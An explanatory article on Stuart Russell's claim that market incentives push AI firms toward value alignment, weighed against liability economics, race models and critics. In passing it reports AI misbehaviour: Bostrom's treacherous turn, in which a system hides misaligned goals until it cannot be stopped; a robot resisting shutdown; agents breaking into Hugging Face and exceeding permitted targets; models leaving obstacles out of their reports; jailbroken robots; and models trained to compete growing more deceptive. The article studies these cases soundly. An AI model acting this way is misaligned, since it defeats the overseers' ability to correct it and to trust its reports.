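# Stuart Russell's argument that commercial incentives push firms toward value alignment

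## What Russell argued, and where he said it

Stuart Russell is a British-American computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence with Peter Norvig. Between 2014 and 2017 he argued in essays, interviews and talks that companies would have strong commercial reasons to solve what he called the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine's objective match what people want, including what nobody thought to specify. His example was a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat for the children's dinner. He said one such incident would put the whole domestic robot industry out of business, so robot makers have every reason to get the values right beforehand. The argument depends on market discipline, which is the pressure that lost sales, lost reputation and falling share prices put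 on firms without regulation.

### The comment of November 2014

Russell's first contribution was a reply to a talk by the computer scientist and musician Jaron Lanier, which the online magazine Edge published on 14 November 2014. Lanier thought that recent warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk missed the point. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) called the idea of a coming superhuman machine a mythology, close in structure to a religion. He argued that if somebody invents a cheap assassination drone, society has to deal with the drone, and it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm send it out. Edge invited comments of up to 500 words and lists eighteen contributors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines smarter than people, was part of the background. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit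 that works on those dangers, complained in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) that some of the contributors had probably not had time to read the book.

Russell's comment, "Of Myths and Moonshine", came late. A reader posted its opening on the forum LessWrong in the last week of November. Russell granted that many arguments for alarm were poor, especially those in which machines spontaneously become conscious and evil. He worried instead about machines that are simply good at making decisions. Such a machine picks the actions it expects to score best on its utility function, the measure of success it tries to maximize. A human designer presumably supplies that function and may get it wrong. A capable enough machine will also try to stay in operation and acquire resources whatever its task, because both help it finish the task.

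He then gave a short mathematical reason why a slightly wrong utility function can produce a very wrong result. If a machine controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, they may hate the outcome.

A robot vacuum cleaner shows why (the example and its numbers are not Russell's). The robot can run at any power level p, and it needs 40/p minutes to clean the floor. Higher power also makes more noise, and the family minds each unit of power as much as 1.6 extra minutes of cleaning. The total burden on the family, measured in minutes, is therefore 40/p + 1.6p. It is lowest at p = 5, where cleaning takes eight minutes and the noise is as bad as another eight. If the designer includes only cleaning time in the objective, the robot runs at the motor's maximum power. With a maximum of 10, it finishes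 in four minutes, but the burden rises from 16 to 20. With a maximum of 40, it finishes in one minute and the burden is 65. The designer never asked for noise, but the robot could save time by making more of it, and a more powerful motor let it go further.

Russell did not make the economic argument in this comment. He did not mention the cat example or the collapse of an industry, or discuss what customers would do. He wrote only that "for practical reasons" people would need to solve value alignment even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate in the human environment. He could have meant that such machines would not sell without it, but he could as easily have meant that they would be useless or dangerous. The comment mentions commercial money only as something that speeds up AI research and so brings the problem closer.

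Russell also opposed state regulation of basic AI research, which he called "both infeasible and misdirected", given what AI could do for people. He wanted the field to change its own goal from intelligence as such to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. He left open what governments should do about finished products. He soon softened his view on feasibility. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter whose references run to 2017, he still said that nobody was proposing to curtail AI research, but added that it could be done if necessary. As a precedent, he cited the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and, by his account, decided against engineering human beings.

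### How the cat came in

Russell added the economic argument two months after the comment, in his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015, which asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. Nearly 200 people had answered in January, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015). Russell wrote that there were "solid economic incentives" to solve the value alignment problem as machines move into the human environment. He had domestic robots and self-driving cars in mind. He did not specify who would be harmed if a firm failed to solve the problem, or what they would lose.

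Russell made this argument in an interview published in April 2015 as Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He said a domestic robot has to share a good cross-section of human values, or it will do things like put the cat in the oven because the children are hungry and there is no food. After one or two such events, people would lose confidence and stop buying. He also expected a "values industry" to develop. KQED's radio piece from the same year, *Stuart Russell on Why Moral Philosophy Will Be Big Business in Tech*, describes how that might work. Robot makers would get values from a specialist "values company" and load them into the machine. Nobody will buy a robot that cooks a cat, so, in the reporter's paraphrase of Russell, it was only a matter of time before tech companies, universities and the government poured in resources. Of these, only tech companies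 are under much market pressure.

By September, Russell was arguing that a single robot's mistake could ruin the industry. *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, his short essay for TIME's *Question Everything* series, said that cooking the cat "will be the end of the domestic robot industry". He added that firms would have to solve the value alignment problem "long before" anyone built a superintelligent machine, which makes the example relevant to the larger danger in Bostrom's book.

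The best-known wording came in June 2016, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where Russell explained that the robot does not realize that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. The example illustrates the 2014 argument. The robot's objective covers nutrition but leaves out the cat's life, so the robot sacrifices the cat.

*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* repeats the passage almost word for word, but now calls the incentives "near-term" and adds a different kind of product. Russell expected personal digital assistants to become a significant market soon, and an assistant that quickly learns its owner's complicated preferences has obvious advantages. In this case a firm gains by getting values right, even without the threat of a scandal. But the gain comes from pleasing the owner, and one of Russell's own examples shows the limits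 of that. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a TED talk of April 2017, Russell (2017) imagined an assistant whose owner has double-booked his wedding anniversary with a meeting with the secretary-general. The assistant fixes this by having the secretary-general's plane delayed. Russell offered it as a case of weighing different people's preferences badly. A minute or so later he came to the cat, with a newspaper headline about a deranged robot, and said that this one incident would finish the industry. He did not compare the two cases, but an owner who would certainly return the robot that cooked the cat might be rather pleased with the assistant that delayed the plane.

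Over these two years, Russell made his prediction stronger. He went from "one or two" incidents to one, and from a loss of confidence to the death of an industry. He gave no new evidence for the stronger version, and may have changed the wording only to fit a magazine page or get a laugh from an audience. The Quanta version is easier to defend and supports most of the same argument, since a firm that expects to lose half its customers already has a good reason to be careful.

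### What the money would buy

A commercial incentive gives firms a reason to pay for alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment is technically possible. Russell's proposed method was inverse reinforcement learning, which he had worked on since the late 1990s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and looks for behavior that raises it. An inverse reinforcement learning program observes a person's behavior and infers what score the person seems to be trying to raise. Russell's answer on Edge gave the example of a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning and learns that the owner values coffee at that time.

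Russell explained in the chapter that simple imitation will not work, because the robot should learn that its owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. Watching silently is also a slow way to learn, and the owner would do better to explain the coffee machine and show the robot where the spare coffee is. Russell and his colleagues therefore recast the problem as a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The human knows the reward, at least in the sense of acting on it. The robot does not know it, but its payoff is exactly the human's reward, so the human has reason to teach and the robot has reason to ask questions.

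A robot that is unsure what a family wants has a reason to ask before it cooks the cat. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot planning dinner sees a 90 percent chance that the family will like it, a gain of 10, and a 10 percent chance that they will be appalled, a loss of 50. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Asking a parent who can veto the plan has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, provided that asking has no drawbacks and the parent knows best, because the parent would veto the appalling dinner. A robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking. The same reasoning gives an uncertain robot a motive to leave its off switch alone, since people will presumably use the switch to prevent something they do not want. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes a later talk in which Russell hoped for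 a robot that calls the mother to ask whether cat is acceptable.

Russell thought this would be difficult. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their actions are an unreliable guide to their values. For example, someone who loses a chess game did not want to lose. People also disagree with one another, and some of them are evil. In Scientific American, Russell said that a solution good enough to move forward with was "feasible but not easy".

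Russell presented the commercial incentive as one of several reasons for optimism and never claimed it would be enough on its own. His Edge answer gives five reasons, with the incentive third. The others are the huge record of what people do and how others react, the ability of machines to share what they learn, his sense that values are no harder to learn than the rest of the world, and the option of building cautious machines that consult people before any serious action. In the TIME essay and the TED talk he kept only the record of human behavior and the incentive, in that order.

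### The argument in five steps

Russell never set the economic argument out formally. Put together, his versions come to this:

1. Need: robots that work in homes must share most human values, or they will do harm that any person would have known to avoid.
2. Visibility: people will see these failures and understand what went wrong.
3. Punishment: buyers will abandon the whole product category, including the brands that did nothing wrong.
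4. Investment: firms foresee this and pay for alignment before they sell.
5. Carry-over: what firms learn from household robots will serve for far more capable machines.

Of the five, Russell argued hardest for need, which is also the best supported. The 2014 mathematics supports it, as does the difficulty of writing a list of prohibitions, because a designer can forbid only the mistakes he can think of. Russell's slides for a talk hosted by MIRI, *AI: The Story So Far*, combine need and incentive in one line: alignment is necessary "even for subintelligent systems in human environments; strong economic incentives!"

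Russell assumed that customers would notice a failure, and his example makes that assumption easy to miss, because a family notices when its cat is in the oven. Lanier's essay, which started the discussion, has a case that fits the argument much less well. He complained that people accept what recommendation software tells them to watch, buy or read because they have nothing to compare it with, and that nobody can tell from outside whether such a system is measuring their tastes or manipulating them. If customers never learn of a failure like that, they cannot punish the firm for it.

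Russell supported the claim that buyers would punish the whole industry mainly with his example of a robot that cooks the family cat. He added little else beyond a remark in the chapter that nuclear power had largely failed to deliver because of accidents. He did not explain why buyers would stop buying robots altogether instead of switching to a brand with a clean record. Firms will invest in value alignment if they believe this punishment would happen and look far enough ahead to act on that belief.

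Russell was least sure whether solutions for household robots would carry over to superintelligence, the question that matters most to anyone worried about it. The phrase "long before" implies only that firms will start early, not that a solution for kitchen robots will still hold for something much more intelligent. The vacuum cleaner example suggests a reason for doubt, since the same omission lost the family 4 with a weak motor and 49 with a strong one. In his Edge answer, Russell conceded that nobody yet understood how much the danger from small errors in alignment might grow as decision-making improved. In the Quanta Magazine interview, right after the cat example, he asked whether well-behaved systems would continue to behave well as they became more intelligent, or would need better and better value functions to tie up the loose ends, and said, "I don't know the answer yet."

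## The case that selling AI requires aligning it

Russell's cat example is hypothetical, but buyers have often abandoned real products after an accident. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) collected some of the worst cases in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* to show that the fear of losing customers can keep products safe. The two economists doubted that customers of widely sold products gain much from the right to sue the manufacturer. They argued that market discipline already gives firms a reason to be careful, and that lawsuits are an expensive way to add to it, since the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs for each dollar that reaches a victim.

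### What buyers do after an accident

In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated Tylenol capsules, and the painkiller's market share fell from 35 percent to 5. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90 percent of its sales in 1996, when E. coli in its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's American sales dropped by 69 percent in the late 1980s after reports that its cars sped up on their own, though a US study later attributed the problem to driver error.

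Most of these customers presumably switched to another brand. Russell predicted that robot buyers would give up on the whole category. The closest case in Polinsky and Shavell's list is cranberries, whose sales fell by two-thirds after people learned that some of the berries carried a potentially toxic pesticide. But shoppers could hardly tell one grower's cranberries from another's, whereas a robot has its maker's name on it, so Audi is probably a better guide to how robot buyers would react. Buyers can also return to a brand after a scare. Tylenol was back to 24 percent by that Christmas, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave out coupons for free bottles.

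A reputation for safety can also raise sales. Volvo charges a premium for its cars, and Cirrus Design became the bestselling maker of four-seat, single-engine planes largely because its planes carry a parachute that can lower the whole aircraft to the ground. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that saves the user $100 in accident losses. If users know this, they will pay the extra $25, and the manufacturer will fit the guard even if no law or lawsuit forces it to.

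This works only if buyers learn about the harm and connect it with the product. Polinsky and Shavell expect a weak response when the losses are small, rare, hard to trace, delayed by years, or concealed. They expect the strongest response when the product sells in large numbers, because journalists and regulators watch such products, and when the firm is large, has several product lines, and plans far ahead. The victims also have to be customers. A chemical company whose plant explodes does not lose sales because its neighbors are hurt. The robot that cooks its owner's cat would meet these conditions about as well as any product could.

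Polinsky and Shavell, however, credit regulation as well as market forces, and much of their evidence comes from cars, drugs and aircraft, which are heavily regulated. They cite studies of several industries, including small aircraft, in which a surge of lawsuits brought no noticeable fall in accidents. Those studies suggest that lawsuits added little to safety, but they don't separate the effect of worried customers from that of the Federal Aviation Administration. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) strongly disputed the whole argument in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, and Polinsky and Shavell stood by their position in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*.

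### The incentive without a scandal

Tobias Baumann, a researcher who works on preventing suffering on a vast scale, applied the economic argument to advanced AI in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment* (2018). Unlike Russell's example of a robot that kills the family cat, his argument does not depend on an accident. He argues that a powerful system is of little economic use if it does not reliably do what its owner wants, so firms will invest heavily in fixing misalignment once it becomes a serious obstacle.

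Baumann used "narrow" alignment, also called direct alignment, to mean that an AI system behaves broadly as its human operators intend. He separated this from whether the operators' goals are good, and from cases where many obedient systems together produce a result that nobody chose.

Baumann also had reasons to think that spending on alignment would succeed. Engineers can set a machine's goals and inner structure, which no employer can do with an employee, and they need only one method that works. Nobody is trying to stop them from finding it, so he considered direct alignment an engineering problem. He contrasted it with climate change, which gets plenty of attention but remains unsolved because it is mostly a coordination problem.

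He put the chance of success at about 90 percent, or 80 percent after allowing for thoughtful people who were less hopeful. These are personal estimates, based on the commercial incentive and also on his expectation that AI would arrive gradually, or be spread across many separate systems, so that people could deal with problems as they came up.

### Finding faults and fixing them

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Berkeley center that Russell had founded, gave that last idea more weight in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He guessed a 90 percent chance that AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-term future. His main reason was that weaker systems would fail first, in ways that people would survive and learn from. He pointed out that researchers had noticed unfair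 AI systems and responded with "a ton of research into fairness", although companies kept the systems in use.

Shah's estimate depends heavily on gradual progress. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent or more. His estimate also depends on developers fixing the cause of a fault. AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* identifies this as a central disagreement with MIRI researchers, who generally expected developers to have incentives to hack around a problem and release the system again. Shah said historical case studies could change his mind. He was relying less on customers than on AI researchers' conscience and their own wish to stay alive.

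Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, was much more dismissive of the worry. In the autumn of 2019 he argued with Russell in public about a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Russell said that if the robot had a button that disabled people, it would use it on anyone who might switch it off. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards", just as nobody builds cars without brakes. He said there would be mistakes, as when early jetliners lost their wings, and that engineers would correct the machine's objective when they saw them. He added that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion.

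Russell thought the Facebook example proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used and had to change it afterward. LeCun's account is also hard to reconcile with Russell's economic argument. A firm can learn from its failures only if customers forgive the first few, but Russell's robot makers are careful because customers will not forgive even one. The Tylenol case suggests that LeCun was closer to the truth about customers. If so, firms can recover more easily and have less reason to get everything right before launch.

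The essay *Fetch The Coffee!* makes a better argument for LeCun's position than LeCun did. It distinguishes a coffee trolley, whose makers program every detail, from a general servant that can follow requests nobody prepared it for. The servant has to work out whose coffee is meant, how much to bring, and that it should not freeze the coffee to avoid spills. A machine that gets all of this right from general understanding would probably also understand that killing a bystander would defeat the purpose of the errand. If so, some safeguards come with the ability firms are selling. Similarly, a robot that understands a request to cook something the children will like should know not to cook the family cat. Commenters replied that a machine can understand what people want and still pursue something else. One imagined a servant that maximizes the number of requests it satisfies by breeding creatures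 that make easy requests.

Defenders of this general view can now cite real systems as evidence. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that nobody has seen today's models plot to take over the world in their written reasoning, and that the models are not clever enough to hide such a plot there. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* partly agrees. It is very worried about future systems but approves of how current ones behave, and it expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults that are easy to detect.

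Shah now leads work on alignment and safety for human-level AI at Google DeepMind. In June 2026 he told the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he still expected developers to foresee and address many of the problems. But he did not count the good behavior of current models as much evidence, because his original worry was about systems whose arguments people can no longer follow, and he did not think such systems existed yet.

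### Whether alignment makes a better product

The best early evidence that selling AI requires aligning it came from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study. The study started with GPT-3, which could continue text fluently but often failed to do what the user asked. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, then trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to produce answers that the second scored highly.

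People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 percent of the time. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers. This strongly supports Baumann's claim that obedience sells, and it concerns direct alignment almost entirely. The models usually did what the user asked even when the result could harm someone else.

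By 2026, OpenAI was advertising alignment. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, OpenAI calls it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and tells customers that they can delegate tasks with more confidence. OpenAI had built a new test after some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the finished product, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI responded to an embarrassing failure with a better model and then used the improvement as a selling point, as the optimists predict firms will do.

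The next release had more mixed results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reported that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work and otherwise scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI was quick to fix a fault that customers would dislike, but customers may not discover this fault themselves, because a report that doesn't mention the missing file can make the work look finished.

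AI buyers rely on the seller's own tests much more than buyers of cars and chainsaws, who can turn to *Consumer Reports*. Shah would like trusted outside scorecards, so that companies could compete to advertise themselves as the safest. His favorite is AI Lab Watch, which one person runs, though he was not sure it was useful yet.

### Whether a robot would spare the cat

For a long time, nobody knew how to give a robot a rule like "do no harm". In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) recall a roboticist's complaint from 2009 that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are written in English, which leaves no clear way to program them. Language models have mostly removed that difficulty. Researchers at Google DeepMind can now write rules of behavior, which they call a constitution, in ordinary English and put them at the start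 of the model's instructions.

The researchers built a benchmark called ASIMOV to test whether a model understands such rules. The model judges, from pictures or text, whether an action would be safe or desirable in a given situation. Its score is the share of its answers that match people's judgments of the same cases. With one machine-written constitution, the score was 68.7 percent. It rose to 80.6 percent after a program amended the rules.

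Google DeepMind applied the test to its robot models in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), using text scenarios drawn from real injury reports. Gemini Robotics-ER, which the company had adapted to reason about physical surroundings, and the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash both showed a strong grasp of physical danger and performed about equally well. The general model's result fits the argument in *Fetch The Coffee!*, since much of the common sense seems to come from general training. The company had also trained the robot model on questions of this kind, so that model's score is weaker evidence.

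A later report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), introduces a second version of the benchmark that also covers the severity of possible injuries and the consequences of actions. The report describes several layers of protection: the model assesses safety before it acts, separate low-level systems prevent collisions, and an automated process keeps searching for weaknesses.

A robot running on a current model would therefore probably spare the cat, because the model has learned from a large share of human writing that a pet is worth more than its meat. But ASIMOV tests a model's answers about actions, and a robot could still act differently in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues also note that other researchers had already used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, to cause safety failures in commercial robots.

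The number of robots matters too. Suppose a million households each had a robot that made dinner every night, for a total of 365 million dinners a year. If the robots made this mistake once in a billion dinners, one of them would still cook a cat about every three years. If Russell was right that a single case would end the industry, even these robots would not be safe enough to sell, and a test would need billions of questions to detect the problem.

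Google DeepMind's work is good evidence that at least one large firm invests in alignment before home robots are common, but weaker evidence that customers are the reason. Shah said DeepMind had a safety team well before he joined and was spending money on it that it "didn't really need to spend".

### What alignment costs

One objection is that alignment makes a product worse in other ways, so firms will do as little of it as they can. InstructGPT provides some evidence for this, because training on human feedback lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. OpenAI recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the process. Training the largest model on human answers and rankings also took little computing, less than 2 percent of what GPT-3 itself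 had needed.

GPT-6 Astra was also both more capable and better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes for Sol. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how capable Astra would have been with less work on alignment, but any loss of capability was too small to stop the company from selling a faster and more obedient product.

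Shah described a difficulty that such scores do not measure. Google DeepMind has to produce a single model that follows instructions, runs fast, works in many languages and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly interfere with any of the others. Filters outside the model are much easier to adjust, but they cannot solve every problem. So the company makes only a few of the many possible safety improvements at a time. Shah advises people who want another one to specify exactly what the company should do and show that it will not hurt anything else the company cares about.

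## Why critics say commercial pressure is not enough

A firm that weighs each safety measure against other uses of the money may spend much less on safety than would be best for its customers, its rivals or the public.

### One firm's testing protects its rivals

Russell claims that a single household robot cooking the family cat would finish the industry. If so, firms share a reputation, and one firm's failure would drive away every firm's customers. Each firm then has a reason to let the others pay for safety, even though the shared risk sounds like a strong reason for care.

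Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten robot makers each expect $1 billion in future profit. One of them could spend $30 million on testing that cuts the chance of an industry-ending failure by one percentage point. The testing is worth $100 million to the industry (1 percent of $10 billion) but only $10 million to the firm that pays for it, so the firm declines to do it.

A firm would gain the same $10 million if customers punished only the brand at fault, because it can lose its own future profit only once. Russell makes the stronger prediction that buyers would abandon the whole category, but this would give a firm no extra reason to test its own robots. It may even weaken the incentive, because a careful firm could no longer hope to win a careless rival's customers.

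If all ten firms tested and each cut the risk by a point, each would spend $30 million and gain $100 million, for a net gain of $70 million. But a firm that left the testing to the other nine would spend nothing and gain $90 million, so it would do better by not testing.

Robots can also hurt people who never bought one. Suppose the same failure would do $20 billion of harm to outsiders. The testing is then worth another $200 million to society, but nothing more to the firm unless somebody can make it pay for that harm. Lawsuits help less than one might expect because, as Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000.

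By the same reasoning, a firm worth $1 billion ignores at least $19 billion of the harm, and it may ignore all of it. If the firm's worth consists of future robot sales, the failure will already have wiped out that value, leaving nothing for a court to take. If the firm also has $1 billion in cash and buildings, the threat of a lawsuit makes testing worth another $10 million, for a total of $20 million, which is still less than the tests cost. Shavell added that such firms also enter businesses they should stay out of, such as an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

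He found the problem less severe when courts hold a firm liable only for negligence, because a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing. If the chance of failure is 5 percent without the tests and 4 percent with them, skipping them puts the $1 billion in cash and buildings at a 5 percent risk, an expected loss of $50 million. Testing removes that loss and also protects $10 million of future profit, so the firm would spend the $30 million. But the court has to know which tests a careful robot maker would have run, which is hard to determine for a new technology.

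Compulsory insurance is another possible answer. A fair premium for the full $20 billion would be $1 billion, and testing would cut it to $800 million, so the firm would test at once. It might also reconsider selling robots at all, which Shavell would count in favor of the policy, since the premium makes the firm face the harm it could do to others. But the insurer must be able to check how careful the firm is. If it can't, a fully insured firm has even less reason to take care than an uninsured one, which at least risks its own assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also warned that such rules can shut out some firms with few assets that ought to be in the business.

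Russell proposed a different remedy. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he retold the cat story and argued that, because one careless firm could destroy the industry, firms have a strong economic reason to form safety consortia and enforce common standards. This approach has worked in at least one industry, nuclear power. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, compared the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, with Responsible Care, a program run by the American chemical industry. Observers generally think the nuclear scheme has done better. Askell and her colleagues suggested that this may be because a government agency monitors it and can impose real penalties, which would mean that the best example of an industry policing itself depends partly on a regulator.

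A large enough firm would pay for the tests alone, without an agreement. In the example, any firm that expects more than $3 billion of the industry's $10 billion would gain more than the tests cost. This may describe some AI markets, which a few companies dominate, but it does nothing for outsiders.

### Buyers want a robot that is loyal to them

A product can harm other people even when it works exactly as its owner wants. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, the kind Baumann expected firms to achieve, from social alignment, in which an AI system also respects the interests of everyone else it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside the sale and so are not reflected in the price.

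In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people using a social network, and it makes them more politically polarized. If this dismays Mark, he has a direct alignment problem and a reason to fix it. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The harm to the public is the same in both cases, but in the second Mark has no use for a better-aligned system.

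Russell described a similar problem in *Human Compatible*. He imagined a robot, Robbie, that cares only about the wishes of its owner, Harriet. If Harriet is indifferent to other people, Robbie might steal from online bank accounts for her. Russell thought making her strictly liable would only lead Robbie to steal undetectably. Even a law-abiding Robbie would cut in line and find countless legal ways to benefit Harriet at other people's expense, which would become intolerable if millions of robots did it.

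He also wrote that "no one would buy" the opposite design, a robot that cared equally about everybody, so nobody would build one. He suggested giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps depending on what she had paid, and having society compensate her when it wanted Robbie to help others. This is a large concession for someone who had argued that sales would push firms toward human values, and his cat argument still holds only because the cat belongs to the customer.

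The economist Robin Hanson doubted that loyal robots would be such a menace. In "Russell's Human Compatible", his review of the book on Overcoming Bias, he objected that Russell seemed to imagine a world in which only Harriet has an advanced robot. If almost everyone has one, he argued, the other robots will watch for cheating and work together to discourage it. Hanson saw no reason why smart robot servants would then cause more trouble than smart human servants do. He also pointed out that Russell's compromise did not solve the problem Russell had raised, since giving any extra weight to Harriet's wishes could still lead her robot, Robbie, to steal for her.

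Hanson's reply is convincing about theft and line-cutting, where the victim is present and has a robot that can object. It is less convincing about Mark's recommendations, which may harm everyone slightly and give nobody in particular a reason to complain. The protection Hanson describes also comes from rules and other people's robots, not from Harriet's willingness to pay.

Customers do pay for some kinds of social alignment. Jessica Dai, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noted that Anthropic sold its chatbot Claude mainly as helpful, harmless and honest, and harmlessness presumably extends to people other than the customer. But in *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Dai thought that commercial incentives often turned alignment research into "product development in disguise". She argued that training a chatbot on rankings of answers makes it sound good, which is easier than making it good.

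### Customers cannot punish a fault they never see

Nick Bostrom described the most dangerous form of this problem in *Superintelligence* in 2014. In his scenario, AI gradually comes to run trains, cars, factories and household robots. Some of these systems cause accidents, as when a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgment, engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Earlier warnings look foolish, and whole industries and many careers now depend on further progress. Developers then build a much more general system, test it in isolation, find it cooperative and release it.

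But a system with the wrong goals might have passed the same tests. If it understood that people would shut down or retrain a machine that misbehaved, it would behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Until then the system has hidden misalignment, a fault in its objectives that does not show in its behavior toward buyers or testers.

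Critics accept that market discipline mostly works. Customers notice crashes, firms fix the causes, and the safety record improves. But critics say this record shows only that the systems have become better at avoiding mistakes, while Russell's argument also treats it as evidence of what the systems would do with much more power.

Gradual progress offers some protection, because if weaker systems fail first, as Rohin Shah expects, their early attempts at deception should be clumsy enough to catch. But someone has to look for them, and ordinary customers are badly placed to do so. Askell and colleagues compared AI with aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor method if a failure might be irreversible. A large enough catastrophe would also end the company's business, so lawsuits and lost sales could not punish it.

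### Competition rewards speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show why developers might neglect safety even if they fear a disaster. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

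Suppose there are n teams, and none knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which has probability 1/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

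"Racing to the Precipice" models AI development as a race in which teams can get ahead by cutting precautions. Suppose capability and cutting precautions matter equally in the race (μ = 1), and each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1). If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams an 80 percent risk. If teams consider a rival's win only half as bad as a disaster (e = 0.5), two teams take every precaution, but five still run a 60 percent risk. When two teams with e = 1 can see each other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

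The model has no customers and only one race, so it cannot show how much market discipline would help. Askell and colleagues describe when market discipline should help. Buyers must learn about the harm and firms must plan far ahead, as in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis. Firms must also know how safe their own products are, and buyers must care enough about safety to act on it.

Askell and colleagues thought market pressure was less likely to ensure safety in AI than in most industries. Even the developers struggle to measure how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on outsiders. Drug companies also gain a great deal by getting to market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attributed this to regulation, industry standards and liability as well as the market.

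They conceded, though, that being first may not be worth much. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think these advantages often outweigh a head start. If that is true of household robots, a firm loses little by testing for another six months. A race that lasts for years also gives rivals time to build trust and to retaliate against anyone who breaks an agreement.

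El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models when developers train them to compete. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each text and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most readers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict what the readers thought of both versions. GPT-4o checked the models' writing for deception and other harmful content.

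Such content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the models were instructed to be truthful. With the variant method, Qwen's social media posts won about 57.5 percent of contests against the untrained model's posts, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama's sales pitches won about 56 percent, and the share containing misrepresentation rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. One pitch praised a watch case's soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

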